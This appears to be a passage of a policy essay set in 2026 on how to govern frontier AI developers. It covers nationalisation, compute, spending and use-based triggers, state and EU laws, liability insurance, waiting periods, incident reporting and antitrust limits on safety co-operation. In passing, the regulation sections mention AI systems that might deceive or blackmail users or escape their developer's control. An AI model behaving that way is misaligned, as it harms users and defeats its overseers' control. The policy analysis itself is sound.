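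Schneier and Sanders's proposal depends on the companies failing, and a failing developer might find a private buyer first. They would also bring pay into line with the civil service and let anyone who objected leave. If other companies were still paying much more, the state could end up owning the buildings and chips without the people who knew how to use them. That matters less if the aim is to provide a reliable public service, which seems closer to what Schneier and Sanders want, than if it is to build the world's best model.

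In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the national security journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) wants the government to take over AI companies whether or not they fail, and to pay their owners nothing. He suggests using the Defense Production Act to do this. He regards AI as a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few rich men, and its ownership as a question of sovereignty. Researchers at these companies have warned that AI might kill everyone, so he can fairly ask why voters should leave the decision to them.

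Existing law is an obstacle to Ackerman's argument for state ownership. The Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War, and Congress let the Defense Production Act's original powers to requisition property lapse in 1953. Congress could pass a new law, but the Constitution requires fair compensation when the government takes private property. Schneier and Sanders mention talk of trillion-dollar valuations for OpenAI and Anthropic, and put all federal spending on research and development at $200 billion a year. Buying one company at that price would cost as much as five years of that spending. Ackerman's argument also treats the state as the safer owner, which is not obvious to people who worry about surveillance or autonomous weapons.

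In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer opposes every form of government control of AI, including Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for the public to own half of the large AI companies and the Trump administration's reported talks about taking stakes in them. Thierer argues that people discover which ideas work through competition, and that a government with a stake would have to decide which companies and technical approaches deserved support. He prefers broad taxes and general regulations.

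His objection to outright ownership is strong, since rival companies have driven much of the progress so far. It is weaker against a small non-voting stake, which would bring in money but give officials little say over research. But the government would still profit from the companies it was supposed to regulate, a conflict of interest much like the Atomic Energy Commission's.

### Would a seized laboratory keep working?

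In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a pseudonymous former technical worker at a frontier developer, argues that a government could take over a laboratory and lose what made it valuable. Unlike a steel mill, which follows a known recipe, an AI laboratory depends on researchers' unwritten knowledge of what to try next, and the best of them are often rich enough to leave. In the essay's scenario, a government forces a company to remove a model's refusals. The work takes twice as long as usual, and a few senior people resign. Investors worry about political risk, so the company struggles to pay for the computing power it has ordered. The government rescues it in return for board seats, and security clearances then slow everybody down. By the time the state has full control, the best models are being built elsewhere.

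This is an explicit thought experiment, and the real dispute went differently. Anthropic released Mythos within six weeks of Hegseth's ultimatum and had the best publicly available model in June. But the company was resisting the government with the support of many employees, so this is weak evidence of how they would have worked under orders. The Manhattan Project is a better counterexample, because eminent scientists worked hard for the state under tight security. But they were at war, and many feared that Germany would get the bomb first. A government might get similar loyalty in a crisis, but probably not in a dispute over contract terms.

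The essay also gives a reason its argument may eventually stop holding. As AI takes over research, the threat of a walkout weakens, and governments know how to pressure the few executives who remain. A state that waits might then take control without damaging what it takes over.

Political scientists have studied the same problem in military research. Johansen and Kruck (2025), in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*, argue that a state cannot get the most out of private experts and control them fully at the same time. Tight control reduces the independence that makes the experts useful, while experts left alone may neglect what the state needs or let a rival have it. The speed of technological change and the strength of foreign competition determine which problem worries officials more. Johansen and Kruck applied this theory to American policy on autonomous weapons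 since the 1990s.

| | Moderate foreign competition | Strong foreign competition |
|---|---|---|
| **Moderate technological change** | 1990s: the state and companies develop skills together | Mid to late 2010s: the state builds up its own skills |
| **Strong technological change** | 2000s to mid-2010s: voluntary guidelines for companies | Early 2020s: binding rules, inspections and penalties |

Military spending is one measure of competition between the United States and China. The United States spent about thirteen times as much as China in the 1990s, but only 3.7 times as much by 2015. The Defense Department responded by putting more money into its own research and setting up a central AI office. The results disappointed many people, partly because companies could attract better staff. Policy moved towards stricter rules for private suppliers.

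The theory fits 2026 fairly well. Technological change and rivalry with China were both strong, and the government relied on contract terms and penalties instead of building its own frontier model. But four periods in one country are a small test, and the dating of technological change is debatable. Johansen and Kruck classify the late 2010s as a time of moderate change, largely because the number of AI patents had levelled off, yet Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. They also report that training compute was doubling every 3.4 months as evidence of faster change in the early 2020s, but OpenAI had found the same doubling time for 2012 to 2018.

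### One project or several?

A government that took over AI development might also merge the leading companies' work into a single project. The research organisation Forethought examined this possibility in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

Merging the projects would end the race between Western companies, which could give researchers more time to test their models. Cotra similarly argues that keeping several companies level with each other leaves them less room for safety work. But China might respond to a single American project by speeding up its own, so the overall effect on racing is unclear. Forethought was also unsure how merging would affect security. Suppose three projects each have a 20 per cent chance, independent of the others, of a spy stealing their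 model weights. The chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 per cent. A single project would be safer if its own chance of theft were lower than that, but every spy would concentrate on it.

The main argument against a merger was that it would concentrate power. With several projects, customers can switch developers, employees can move, and each company's AI can help check the other companies' AI. A single project would remove most of these checks. Forethought tentatively concluded that merging would be a mistake, though it thought making either arrangement safer mattered more than choosing between them. But if Cotra is right about fast progress, the projects may not stay level for long, and the choice may then be between a dominant company and a dominant state.

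### How far is AI like the bomb?

Aschenbrenner's forecast, Ackerman's call for seizure and several of the proposals that Hatz reviews draw on the history of nuclear weapons. The comparison works best for danger and rivalry. Both technologies could do enormous harm and have civilian and military uses, and governments fear a rival getting ahead in either. Nuclear history also contains a warning about how rivals may react to plans for control. In 1946 the Soviet Union rejected an American proposal for an international body to control all dangerous nuclear work, which it saw as a way to preserve America's lead. China could see an American state monopoly on advanced AI in much the same way.

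The comparison works much less well for custody. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which is scarce and hard to make, and a country that gives one bomb away has one fewer. Anyone who gets a copy of a model's weights can easily make more, and the owner may not notice that the weights were copied. Some of the works Hatz reviews therefore suggest controlling chips, as the closest equivalent to uranium. Only a few manufacturers make them, but they aren't radioactive, so hidden chips would be harder for inspectors to detect. Controlling chips would also do little to stop people running a model whose weights had already leaked.

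Another difference from atom bombs is that the models a state might want to control have everyday civilian uses. Companies use them to write software, answer customers and look for security flaws. A state that kept the best models to itself would have to deny them to its own economy or become the supplier to millions of customers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, objects to the nuclear comparison for this reason, pointing out that people use his company's chips for video games and medical imaging. He has a commercial interest in loose controls, but his point is sound. Even in nuclear power, the American government kept its monopoly for only eight years.

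The United States' monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted four years, until the Soviet test of 1949. The best open-weight AI models are only months behind the leading models, and Chinese companies could still publish them even if the US government seized every American developer.

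## Should regulation attach to the developer, the model or the use?

Only a few companies can afford to build the most capable AI, but matching it some months later costs far less. Lawmakers regulating AI must decide what the rules apply to. *Entity-based regulation* applies to developers with certain features, such as a large yearly research budget. *Model-based regulation* applies to models with certain features, usually the amount of training compute. *Use-based regulation* applies to what people do with a system, such as screening job applicants. A rule for a few big developers covers all frontier AI only as long as nobody else can build it. If ten engineers with rented chips could, the rule would not cover them.

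### The case for regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan argued for entity-based rules in 2025, after California had failed to enact a model-based law. The bill, SB 1047, would have applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. Nobody had shown that models become dangerous at that threshold. It was a rough guess at where the next generation would begin, based on the assumption that models would improve mainly because developers trained them with more compute.

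That assumption was already weakening. In September 2024, the same month the governor vetoed the bill, OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model that works through a problem before answering. Its answers improve when it spends longer on a problem, and the extra computing power this takes does not count as training. OpenAI also released o1-mini, a much smaller model that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

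Epoch AI's estimates for later models support the argument, since GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 fall below 10<sup>26</sup> while the slightly weaker Grok 4 is well above it. Such estimates are uncertain, which is itself a problem because outsiders cannot easily check which developers have crossed the threshold.

Compute is also hard to count. Developers restart failed training runs from a saved copy, and they train models on text generated by other models. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the calculations wasted in failed runs and those used to generate the text. They expected legislatures to answer differently. The preamble to the EU AI Act counts the generation of synthetic data, whereas California's current law lists several kinds of later training but does not mention generating synthetic data.

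A law could apply specifically to models that have a dangerous ability, such as the ability to help make biological weapons. But developers would then have a reason not to look for that ability, and the public relies on them to find out what their models can do.

Some risks come from a developer's conduct rather than from its models. A developer might let a foreign spy steal an important algorithm, hire a saboteur, or quietly abolish the internal checks meant to prevent both. Risks can also come from a combination of models. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a company with a highly capable agent that lacks secret information about biological weapons, and a weaker model that has it. Each might pass a safety test on its own, so an inspector would have to look at the whole company to see the danger.

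Supporters of regulating the developer compare AI developers with banks rather than drug makers. Regulators approve drugs one at a time, because drug development is slow and a pill rarely becomes riskier after it leaves the factory. A bank's products change constantly, and a failure in its procedures can make a safe product dangerous overnight, so regulators supervise the bank itself. A widely used AI system needs the same continuous attention, since people keep finding new ways around its safeguards.

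The comparison works well for a model that runs on its developer's servers but badly for an open-weight model, because the developer cannot monitor or recall downloaded copies. An open-weight model is more like the pill, and a check before release matters more than supervision afterwards.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The figure is only illustrative. Company budgets change more slowly than models do, and legislators find them easier to follow. A developer might split itself into subsidiaries that each spend less than $1 billion, but courts and bank regulators already have ways to treat companies under common control as one.

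Spending is also hard to count. If an engineer works on both Google's search engine and its Gemini models, somebody would have to decide how much of the engineer's salary counts. This matters less for a company that spends many times the threshold, because its spending would exceed the threshold under any plausible accounting.

An entity-based law could also require a developer to report every few months on any dangerous abilities it has found in anything it is training, storing or running. A law that requires a report on each "new model", by contrast, must specify how much a developer can change an old model before it counts as new.

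### The case for regulating the model

Compute has practical advantages over money. Toner and Fist, summarising a series of workshops in 2023, noted that more training compute usually makes a given type of model more capable, and that regulators can define and verify the amount used fairly easily. A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, so the rules can apply before a dangerous ability appears. Companies that rent out chips could also help identify the largest training runs.

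Toner and Fist did not think a compute threshold would be enough on its own. American banks must report transactions above $10,000, and many customers split large payments into smaller ones to avoid this. AI developers might similarly count calculations in ways that keep them below the threshold. Participants in the workshops therefore considered adding other criteria, such as a model's test scores or how many people use it.

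A stronger argument for model-based rules is that a dangerous model stays dangerous when it is sold. A bankrupt laboratory might sell its weights to a company with no research budget. A duty attached to the model could bind the buyer, but one triggered by $1 billion of research spending could not.

Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that rules for the largest developers would not be enough if models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons. They doubt that strict limits on owning such models would work for long without international co-operation, and they worry about the effect on personal liberty. They would rather spend heavily on defences. They still expect the most advanced developers to create risks of their own, which somebody would have to monitor.

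Because followers soon catch up, supervising the leaders gives a government only a few months' warning of what many other people will be able to do. That warning is still valuable if the government uses the time to prepare.

### The case for regulating the use

The same model can write a poem or reject a loan application, and only the loan decision needs a rule. Bank regulators already understand loans, and their rules can apply whether the model came from Google or from a student. Use-based regulation therefore does not depend on how many organisations can build frontier AI, which is an advantage over rules for large developers. It also leaves developers free to experiment.

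Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that users cannot fix a danger created by a model's training, so it makes little sense to regulate the user of an AI system that might deceive or blackmail them. They also argue that use-based rules burden far more people, citing HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and business users other than small businesses to write risk plans and impact assessments for any AI system that could materially affect a person's access to things like jobs, insurance or education. On a literal reading, a company might have needed both documents to advertise a vacancy on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

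This is a good objection to HB 1709, but a legislature could write a narrower law that lists particular decisions. Deception is harder to solve, because a rule about loans would not cover a model that escapes its developer's control before any customer has used it.

### Three invented developers

Suppose that a laboratory called Atlas spends $6 billion a year on AI research, has $4 billion of revenue and trains its best model with 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. Birch has 40 employees, a budget of $30 million and almost no revenue. It trains a model on answers from Atlas's model, using 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> calculations. Cedar spends $2 billion a year on AI research and has $20 billion of revenue. It trained ten small models with 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> calculations each, and runs hundreds of copies of them as a team.

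| Trigger | Atlas | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model above 10<sup>26</sup> calculations | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| A model above 10<sup>25</sup> calculations | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| A model above 10<sup>26</sup> and revenue above $500 million | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| AI research spending above $1 billion a year | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| Use of AI to screen job applicants | Only if somebody uses its model for this | Only if somebody uses its model for this | Only if somebody uses its models for this |

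Cedar's ten models took a total of 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, but a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> for a single model doesn't apply to that total. Working together, the ten might be as capable as Atlas's one large model. The spending trigger would at least require Cedar to find out whether they are and report the result.

None of the compute or spending triggers applies to Birch. The New York State Senate's original text counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model itself if the computing cost more than $5 million. At $2 an hour for an H100 chip, Birch's training would cost about $5.6 million, so its model would have qualified. But according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models, so Birch would have been exempt.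 The final law does not mention distillation.

A rule for Atlas could still affect Birch indirectly. Birch needs a huge number of Atlas's answers to copy its model, and Atlas can look for customers whose behaviour suggests copying. Anthropic did this when it accused three Chinese companies of copying its models in 2026. An entity-based law could require large developers to watch for such behaviour and report it. That requirement would not help if Atlas published its weights.

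### What the laws require

Three American states have passed laws on frontier AI, but only California's was in force by early December 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a *frontier developer* as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. A *large frontier developer* also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, including that of companies under common control. New York and Illinois use the same two thresholds.

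| | California | New York | Illinois | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 2028 for the safety plan and audit | 2 August 2025 for general-purpose models |
| Compute threshold | 10<sup>26</sup> | 10<sup>26</sup> | 10<sup>26</sup> | 10<sup>25</sup> for the strictest model rules |
| Revenue threshold for full duties | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million | None |
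| Usual deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes | No |

In California, every frontier developer must publish basic information about each new frontier model it releases and report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures somebody. Large developers must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in one of several ways, such as a biological weapon attack.

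The plan must cover the company's conduct as well as its models, including how it protects unreleased weights and manages the risks of using models internally. California therefore combines a partly model-based trigger with company-wide duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan had suggested such a hybrid as a possible intermediate step.

The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amended the state's law before it took effect, adds a requirement that large developers register details of their owners with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank supervisor, and pay a share of the office's costs. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, and the auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer.

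Lawyers disagree about how well these laws fit together. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls the state AI laws an emerging patchwork. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats the three frontier laws as, in effect, a national standard. The three laws cover essentially the same companies but set different deadlines, and Illinois requires companies to pay for an audit.

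The state penalties are small. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation, which is at most 0.2 per cent of its yearly revenue. New York can fine a developer up to $3 million for a second or later violation. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and has had that power since August 2026.

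The EU AI Act combines model-based and use-based rules. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations is presumed to pose *systemic risk*, and its developer must test it, protect it from theft, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 is above this threshold but below the American one. The European Commission can also designate a smaller model, partly based on how many businesses use it, so a model like Birch's could come under these rules if it became popular.

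The EU AI Act's use-based rules ban a few practices, such as some kinds of social scoring, and set conditions for others, such as using software to rank job applicants. The bans have applied since February 2025. Most of the conditions were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them.

### Federal proposals

Members of Congress have proposed several ways to replace or add to the state laws. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 2026 draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would require large developers to publish safety plans and would use the same $500 million revenue threshold as the states. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, states could still regulate how people use AI but not how companies build it. The Future of Privacy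 Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that this limit would last three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* notes that the draft could override all three state frontier laws.

Obernolte introduced a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes a new under secretary of commerce who would set minimum requirements for developers' safety plans and license private organisations to check on them. This is a large change from the state laws, which largely let a developer decide what to put in its own plan. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

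*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published in August 2026 by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would have the government do more of the checking itself. It would apply to developers that have trained or begun to train a model with at least 10<sup>26</sup> calculations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Federal officials would set safety standards and examine each developer, much as the Federal Reserve keeps supervisors at the largest banks. In an emergency, officials could halt a model's development or release, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court within that time to extend it. States could still pass stricter laws, and the scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

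One argument for such a law is that the government already intervenes without one. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* says that in June the Trump administration effectively restricted Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, which amounted to de facto licensing. Published criteria for such decisions and a right to challenge them in court would make them more predictable.

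ARI's trigger would still cover Atlas but not Cedar or Birch. ARI accepts that compute is an imperfect measure, and wants the regulator to revise the threshold regularly and eventually replace it with a test of what models can do. Ball and Ramakrishnan's worry about developers who avoid looking for dangerous abilities would be less serious under ARI's proposal, because government examiners would also run tests.

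A 2025 bill proposed by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal relies more heavily on compute. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that developers would have to submit any system that crossed a compute threshold to the Department of Energy for testing before release.

### Could the rules entrench large developers?

Rules written on the assumption that only large companies can build frontier AI might help make that true. If compliance cost $10 million a year, it would take 0.02% of revenue from a developer with $50 billion and 10% from one with $100 million. Large companies may also influence the rules. Toner and Fist warned of this in 2023, and by summer 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each published a plan for federal legislation. If the rules kept smaller rivals out, people might later conclude that the technology required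 large companies.

Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, shows how regulation can make a market more concentrated. It has applied to firms of nearly every size since May 2018. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that, within a week of the law taking effect, websites were using 15 per cent fewer outside technology suppliers. The websites were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, so the supplier market became 17 per cent more concentrated.

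The American frontier laws avoid most of this problem by exempting small companies from the more expensive duties. In California and New York, the main fines also apply only to large developers. New York exempts academic research at accredited universities in the state, and the EU exempts models developed solely for scientific research. California's law also includes plans for a public computing cluster that would widen access to computing power, but only if the legislature funds the work.

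A company approaching the threshold is in a harder position. If its revenue rises from $499 million to $501 million, it takes on the full duties the following year. The cost of publishing a safety plan is unlikely to matter to a company that can afford a frontier training run. But the possible duties Ball and Ramakrishnan describe go as far as constant inspection of the kind nuclear power stations face. Under rules that strict, a growing company might prefer to sell itself to a rival that already had the necessary staff.

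A compute threshold on its own would reach smaller companies as chips improved. At $2 per chip-hour, a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> calculations costs about $140 million. If the price of computing fell by 30 per cent a year, the same run would cost about $23 million after five years. The revenue threshold protects small developers from this.

Revenue is a poor measure of what a company can build. Safe Superintelligence, an American start-up, had raised about $3 billion by spring 2025 without releasing a product. If such a company trained a model above the compute threshold, California would not require it to publish a safety plan until it had enough revenue. A threshold based on spending would cover such companies and still exempt small ones.

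In passing its law, California's legislature acknowledged that smaller developers may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. From 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions, but only the legislature can change them. The FRONTIER Act would let the new under secretary raise, but not lower, the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending without returning to Congress. That would spare growing companies from rules meant for the leading developers, but it could not bring a company like Birch under those rules.

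## Which institutions from earlier industries would suit AI developers?

Once lawmakers have decided which AI developers to regulate, they must decide what to require of them. Most current proposals borrow institutions from nuclear power, aviation or finance. A borrowed institution will be useful only if AI developers have the problem it solved and the conditions that made it work also exist in AI.

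### Compulsory insurance with a liability cap

The Price-Anderson Act protected the owners of nuclear reactors from financial ruin and guaranteed some compensation for victims of accidents. AI developers have built their systems without such protection, but the victims of an AI catastrophe might find nobody able to compensate them.

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Cristian Trout proposes applying most of the nuclear industry's liability and insurance rules to AI. If a model caused a catastrophe, its developer alone would be liable, even if it had not been negligent. The law would cap this liability and require the developer to insure against it. Trout expects insurers to inspect developers and press for safer methods, as nuclear insurers do, because an accident would cost them money.

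Insurers would struggle to set a price. Suppose eight developers have each worked for four years without causing a $10 billion accident, which gives insurers 32 developer-years of experience. If each developer had a 9 per cent chance of such an accident every year, the chance of seeing none would still be 0.91<sup>32</sup>, or about 5 per cent. Insurers therefore cannot firmly rule out a yearly risk of 9 per cent, or an average cost of $900 million a year for each developer. The true risk could also be close to zero.

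Trout argues that insurers can study how an accident might happen instead of waiting for one. Nuclear insurers did this, but their engineers could trace a reactor's pipes and valves. Risk estimates for AI would be much rougher because nobody can trace a model's behaviour in the same way.

A shared fund would also be harder to arrange. If eight AI developers together promised the same $15 billion as America's reactor owners, each would owe nearly $1.9 billion. The richest could pay, but a flaw common to several companies' models might lead to claims against all those companies at once.

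In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from AI*, Gabriel Weil (2024) suggests making developers pay for the risk of catastrophe before one happens and leaves them unable to pay. Courts would add punitive damages after a small accident that could have been much worse. If an accident did $10 million of harm but had one chance in 1,000 of doing $100 billion, the extra damages might be $100 million. Someone would still have to estimate that probability, but it would be a court instead of an insurer.

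In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball (2025) argues that developers should have some protection from lawsuits over what their customers do. He points out that an electricity company may have to pay if its badly maintained line starts a fire, but not if a customer misuses the power. People can use intelligence for almost anything, so a court would struggle to decide which misuses a developer should have foreseen. Ball also recalls that in the 1980s, unpredictable liability made it hard for American makers of vaccines, aircraft and many other products to afford insurance or even find it. Only about half of the money awarded in American injury lawsuits reaches the victims, compared with an estimated 85 per cent under the federal scheme for vaccine injuries.

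The comparison with electricity is imperfect because a power company cannot tell whether a customer is using its electricity to commit fraud, while a developer that runs a model on its own servers can detect and refuse many harmful requests. It therefore makes sense to hold developers responsible for taking reasonable care to prevent misuse, at least when they can detect it.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in his November essay that companies should pay for harm when they fail to exercise reasonable care, and that obeying AI laws should not excuse them. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the passage in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Europe is going further. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, notes that strict product liability rules take effect there on 9 December 2026. They cover software, and victims will not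 have to prove negligence. Insurers should gradually learn from the resulting claims what ordinary AI accidents cost, but they will learn little about catastrophes.

### Approval and waiting periods

Passengers cannot judge whether an aircraft is safe, so a regulator examines each design before airlines use it. People who use AI models have the same problem. But a model can also be dangerous before release, because the developer uses it internally, including to help build the next model.

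*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a way to control the pace of progress generally. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Amodei suggests the government could block training or releases, and that developers should wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. He rejects a complete pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

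The wait would slow research by less than its full length, because researchers could keep using the previous model. If research goes *k* times as fast with the new model as with the old one, then

delay = length of wait × (1 − 1/*k*),

as long as the project lasts longer than the wait.

| Wait | Delay if the new model makes research 25% faster | Delay if it doubles the speed |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 3 days | 7 days |
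| 60 days | 12 days | 30 days |
| 90 days | 18 days | 45 days |

An attractive feature of the plan is that the rule slows progress only a little when a new model adds little to the speed of research, but much more when progress could accelerate out of control. The evaluators get the full waiting period in either case.

Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference from Amodei's own recommendation to pressure from investors and the race with other developers. Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that six weeks is a substantial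 delay when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company can evidently slow down a little on its own, but it seems unlikely to accept 90 days if its rivals accept none.

Aircraft-style approval doesn't suit products that change as often as AI models. Boeing has sold versions of the 737 since the 1960s, and regulators spent years on the MAX 10. Ball reports that AI developers update their models' weights almost weekly. A regulator that took 60 days to examine one version would finish after eight newer ones were in use. It could ignore small updates, but it would need a rule for what counts as small. Evaluators who work inside the company, with access like an employee's, could follow the changes as they happen. Anthropic has begun to let outsiders do this, including the non-profit METR, which reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice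 as fast with help from AI.

Opponents worry that American developers would wait while Chinese ones did not. Amodei's reply, as Mowshowitz summarises it, is that the United States has other ways to slow China down and a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. The table gives this some support, since even a 45-day wait is much shorter than the roughly four months by which the best open-weight models trail the leaders. The delays would add up over several generations of models, though followers who copy the leaders' models would slow down too.

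A bigger weakness of approval is that regulators cannot take an open-weight model out of use the way they grounded the 737 MAX. A government could ban the model just as quickly, but existing copies would keep working, and people could download new ones from abroad in a few hours. Approval is therefore most useful for models that stay on their developers' servers.

### Accident investigation and shared warnings

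In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a hill in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same hill after a similar misunderstanding. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the other airline. In 1976 NASA began running a confidential reporting system for the whole industry. Pilots who promptly report an accidental violation can normally avoid a penalty, and pilots have less reason to fear NASA because it does not regulate airlines. An independent board investigates crashes, and lawyers cannot use its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

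AI developers need a similar way to warn each other about failures, because a trick that gets round one company's safeguards often works on another's. State laws in California, New York and Illinois require developers to report serious incidents to officials, but that does not guarantee that competitors will get a prompt warning. A company that discovers a failure may prefer to fix it quietly.

Six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. It includes a promise to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* reports that the call has no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Having two of the three leading American developers as signatories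 is useful, but nobody can make them share alerts. Amodei also mentions steps by the White House towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

None of this creates an independent investigator. The closest American precedent in software was the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the government set up in 2022 and modelled partly on air crash investigators. Its 2024 report on Chinese hackers who had read American officials' email concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the break-in. But the board could not compel anyone to give evidence, and some of its members worked for technology companies. The government dismissed the whole board in January 2025, while it was investigating another Chinese hacking operation. An AI board would need members whom officials could not easily remove and the legal power to compel evidence.

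Developers may object that an honest report would give hackers instructions and plaintiffs evidence. Aviation handles this by keeping the early reports confidential and restricting how courts can use the final one. The board could also warn developers about a weakness first and publish the details after they had fixed it. But victims may need the withheld information to win compensation, so lawmakers would have to give them another way to get the underlying facts.

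Finding the evidence would be harder than in aviation. Airlines have to carry flight recorders, which investigators can recover, but the record of what an AI model did is usually on the developer's or customer's computers. A law could require companies to keep such records for a fixed time, but this would not work for someone running a downloaded model at home, who can turn off logging.

### Can rivals agree to be careful?

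After Three Mile Island, American nuclear utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Its inspectors visit every station and share what they learn across the industry, and a poor rating can raise the owner's insurance premiums. The utilities had good reason to co-operate because another accident anywhere might turn the public against all of them. Most had a local monopoly, so they gave up little by sharing information. AI developers face the same threat to their reputations, but they compete for the same customers, so any agreement between them may break competition law.

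AI developers who tell each other about new attacks can better protect their customers, and doing so does not restrict what any of them sells. An agreement to delay new models does, and American courts are suspicious of competitors who agree to limit output, whatever their reasons. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that bidding against each other on price would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Supreme Court rejected this defence.

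In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for developers to improve their models more slowly. Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that these public statements were an illegal agreement. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

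The subscribers will need more than a series of similar statements to prove an agreement. Companies are generally free to ask the government for a law, but a private promise by all four to wait 90 days would be much riskier. The accord that six AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September avoided this problem by dealing mainly with each company's own conduct. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up one of the accord's terms as "police yourselves".

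Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce questioned for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A good precedent is the 2014 statement by the two federal competition agencies that companies could normally share technical information about cyberattacks without breaking antitrust law. Similar guidance on attacks against AI models would probably be enough for most safety research.

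Supporters of an exemption can reply that guidance does not stop private plaintiffs, such as the chatbot subscribers, from suing. Ball suggests that competitors share the information through the government or a private regulator rather than directly. If the aim is to slow down, a law is safer than either guidance or an exemption. Developers who wait 90 days because Congress requires it have not made an agreement with each other, and officials rather than the companies would decide the length of the wait. Co-operation that the government supports can also be hard to end. The government helped aircraft makers to form a patent pool in 1917, during wartime, and took until 1975 to end it.

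### Private regulators

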